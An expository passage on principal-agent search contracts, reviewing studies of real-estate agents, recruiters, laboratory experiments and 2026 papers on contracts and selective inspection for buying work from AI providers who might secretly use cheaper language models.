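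Agents can also fail their clients by searching too slowly. *Agent Listing Inventory and Sales Performance* (2014) studied homes listed on the US east coast between 1999 and 2009 and found that agents with more listings tended to get lower prices and took substantially longer to sell. Divided attention fits this pattern better than early stopping, which should make sales quicker. If a sample includes many overstretched agents, their delays could hide other agents' early stopping.

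The buyer's agent also affects how long a home takes to sell. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts. Homes listed with a lower commission for buyers' agents were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to do so. Barwick and colleagues attribute this to buyers' agents avoiding those homes, rather than to less effort by sellers' agents or differences between sellers.

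That is field evidence for the theory's other distortion, in which pay affects which options the agent examines. *Understanding in‐house transactions in the real estate brokerage industry* finds a similar effect in deals where one brokerage represents both buyer and seller. Agents promoted their own firm's listings more when they earned more by doing so, and this explained about a third of these deals. The effect was weaker when consumers knew more about agents' incentives.

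### Recruiters and laboratory experiments

No comparable test seems to exist for recruiters, whether or not they must refund their contingency fee if the new employee leaves early. Recruitment firms also hire staff for themselves, so a similar comparison is possible in principle, but an employee's value is much harder to measure than a house price. A refund clause does at least leave a record of early departures. If recruiters choose people who will stay just long enough to avoid a refund, departures should jump soon after the refund period ends. However, trial periods and bonuses can end at the same time, which could also cause a jump.

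Laboratory experiments can record every draw, so they could settle much more. *The effect of incentive structure on search in the secretary problem* (Hsiao and Kemp, 2020) compared a flat fee, a commission and a prize paid only for finding the best option. Some participants saw the task described as a house sale, and others saw it without any context.

In the secretary problem, unlike the search in this theory, the searcher can't go back to a rejected option, so the main risk of going on is losing a good option rather than paying for another draw. The experiment therefore tests how pay affects when people stop, but not which contract a principal should offer when draws are costly and hidden. In another laboratory search task, a passive stakeholder also gained from the searcher's choices, but the two had perfectly aligned interests, so the searcher had no reason to stop early.

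Other experiments test parts of the theory without a search. Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Gathering Information Before Signing a Contract*, ran one with 508 participants in which the agent could have private information. The principal faced the same kind of choice as a firm that lowers the target for a bad field to save rent in a good one. Theory helped predict the relative size of principals' offers and when inefficient outcomes occurred. Angst and Borowiecki (2011), in *Delegation and Motivation*, used an experiment with 130 people to study who should have the right to decide. They found that agents often regarded the decision as a burden, which most models of delegated search leave out.

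None of these studies directly tests Ulbricht's menu of bonuses, the debt contract or a bonus that falls towards a deadline. A basic laboratory test could compare two contracts from the running example, where a 15% commission should deliver 0.74 on average and the efficient bonus 0.90. If people behaved as predicted, roughly ten searches under each contract would usually be enough to detect the difference. Real participants would vary more, but even an experiment with a few hundred searches would be cheap.

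### Hidden effort by language models

Companies that buy work from AI providers face a similar problem. They can see the answer, but not which language model produced it or how much computation it used, so a provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Two 2026 papers study contracts for this case.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the agent choose between a cheap and an expensive model, and choose how many tokens, or small pieces of text, the model may generate. The buyer pays a share α of the value of correct answers. For a budget of x tokens, accuracy is

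accuracy = M(1 − e^(−k(x − b)))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k determines how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it uses before it gets anything right. Sreenivas and Larson estimated these numbers for six small open models on mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

One comparison uses Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which reach at most 50% and 82% on the mathematics problems. The larger one costs four times as much per token. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the buyer, the paper's formulas give:

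| Agent's share | Model the agent uses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Buyer keeps | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Small | 510 | 43% | 37 | 3 |
| Just under 37% | Small | 695 | 47% | 30 | 14 |
| Just over 37% | Large | 592 | 70% | 45 | 14 |
| 100% | Large | 804 | 78% | 0 | 62 |

With identical draws, a larger commission lengthens the search gradually. Here, a larger commission has little effect until the agent switches models, at which point accuracy rises by 23 points. The agent also uses fewer tokens after the switch, so a buyer who judged effort by token count would wrongly conclude that effort had fallen.

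Sreenivas and Larson then let a learning algorithm play the agent. It tried different models and budgets under random commissions over 2,000 rounds of 16 questions. For the two Llama models, it learned to switch at a share of 41%, close to the predicted 37%. A second algorithm, playing the buyer, found a commission close to the best one.

When three larger language models made the agent's choices instead, they generally chose the better model more often as the commission rose, but set token budgets below the optimal level. These experiments show that an agent can learn roughly what the theory predicts, but not how commercial providers behave. Sreenivas and Larson also chose many of the prices so that a switch would occur.

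The best commission also leaves the buyer well short of the possible surplus of 62. Sreenivas and Larson show that adding a fixed fee doesn't help if the agent can never pay the buyer. A hurdle would help. If the buyer paid the full value of accuracy above about 62% and nothing for accuracy below that, the agent would choose the large model and the efficient budget and just break even. In practice, the buyer would have to measure accuracy over many questions, because luck affects the results of a batch of 16 too much.

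The agent sets its hidden effort in advance as a token budget, like a recruiter who books all the interviews before seeing anyone, and each extra token adds less than the one before. This isn't search in the usual sense, where a provider would generate one answer at a time, check each and stop at a good one. The bonus that leaves a searcher no rent would apply to that kind of search, but neither paper studies that case.

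### When to pay for an inspection

In Sreenivas and Larson's main model, the buyer can measure accuracy for free. They find that adding a fixed cost for checking doesn't change the best commission, so the buyer only has to decide whether the contract is still worthwhile. The choice is more interesting when the buyer already has a cheap but unreliable measure and can pay for a better one.

Suppose careful work costs an agent 1 more than careless work, and a cheap check passes 60% of careful work and 50% of careless work. Care raises the chance of passing by only 10 percentage points, so the buyer has to pay 10 for each pass to make care worth its cost to the agent. Since careful work passes 60% of the time, the buyer pays 6 on average to get care that costs 1.

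Suppose a thorough inspection passes 80% of careful work and 30% of careless work, whatever the cheap check shows. If the buyer pays only for work that passes both, care raises the chance of payment from 15% to 48%. A payment of 3.03 is then enough, and the buyer pays 1.45 on average plus the cost of inspecting. Work that fails the cheap check earns nothing anyway, so the buyer doesn't need to inspect it. The table gives the buyer's average total cost:

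| Cost of one inspection | Never inspect | Inspect everything | Inspect only work that passes the cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 2.45 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 6.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 6.00 | 9.45 | 6.25 |

Selective inspection is worthwhile here if it costs no more than about 7.6, which is more than seven times the cost of the care it encourages. The buyer mainly saves the rent that an unreliable measure would give the agent.

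*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) calculates such contracts from data on real models. In one case, a provider answers general questions with one of three older OpenAI models. The cheap check is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. For the inspection, a person compares the answer with one from another model, and a favourable comparison is worth $2 to the buyer.

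Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 if the comparison is favourable. The buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The provider then does best by using the most expensive model, and the buyer gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt inspections to the answer. Inspecting short answers works better because the cheapest model tends to write longer answers than the most expensive one.

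In their other case, a provider fixes faults in software, and the buyer can run two tests before deciding whether to run eight more. When tests are cheap, the buyer should run the extra ones if the software passes both initial tests. At a higher cost, the buyer should run them only if the software fails both, presumably because software fixed by a strong model rarely does. At a still higher cost, the buyer should never run them. Saig and colleagues assume that the provider always chooses the most profitable model, so they calculate these results from realistic numbers and do not test how providers behave.

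Inspecting at random can save more because, as with random checks on a recruiter's reports, the buyer can inspect less often if more money depends on each inspection. This can reduce the cost of inspecting almost to zero, but only with enormous and very rare payments, which Saig and colleagues consider unrealistic.

They therefore consider a rule that an inspection can only lower the pay. In the example, the buyer could pay 4.65 for work that passes the cheap check, inspect half of that work, and withhold payment if it fails the inspection. When an inspection costs 5, this lowers the total from 4.45 to 4.01. The buyer has to commit to inspecting half, because whenever it trusts the agent to have taken care, it would rather save the cost of inspecting.

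How much a firm gains from inspecting a recruiter's search depends on what the firm can't measure. If the candidate's value is verifiable and both sides know the field, an audit of the search adds nothing to a bonus. If only the recruiter knows the field, a complete and reliable record of the draws would be worth 0.014 to the firm, less than the cost of one draw.

Inspecting the candidate can be worth much more. Suppose both sides know the field, but the firm has only a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a new employee meets the target of 0.80. A recruiter who sends someone unsuitable then still has a 40% chance of getting the bonus. To make it worthwhile for the recruiter to keep searching, the firm has to raise the bonus from 0.10 to 0.50, and it pays 0.30 on average. If a longer trial made the firm's judgement 90% reliable, a bonus of 0.125 would be enough and the average payment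 would fall to 0.11. The firm should be willing to spend up to 0.19 on that trial, which is more than the cost of nine draws.
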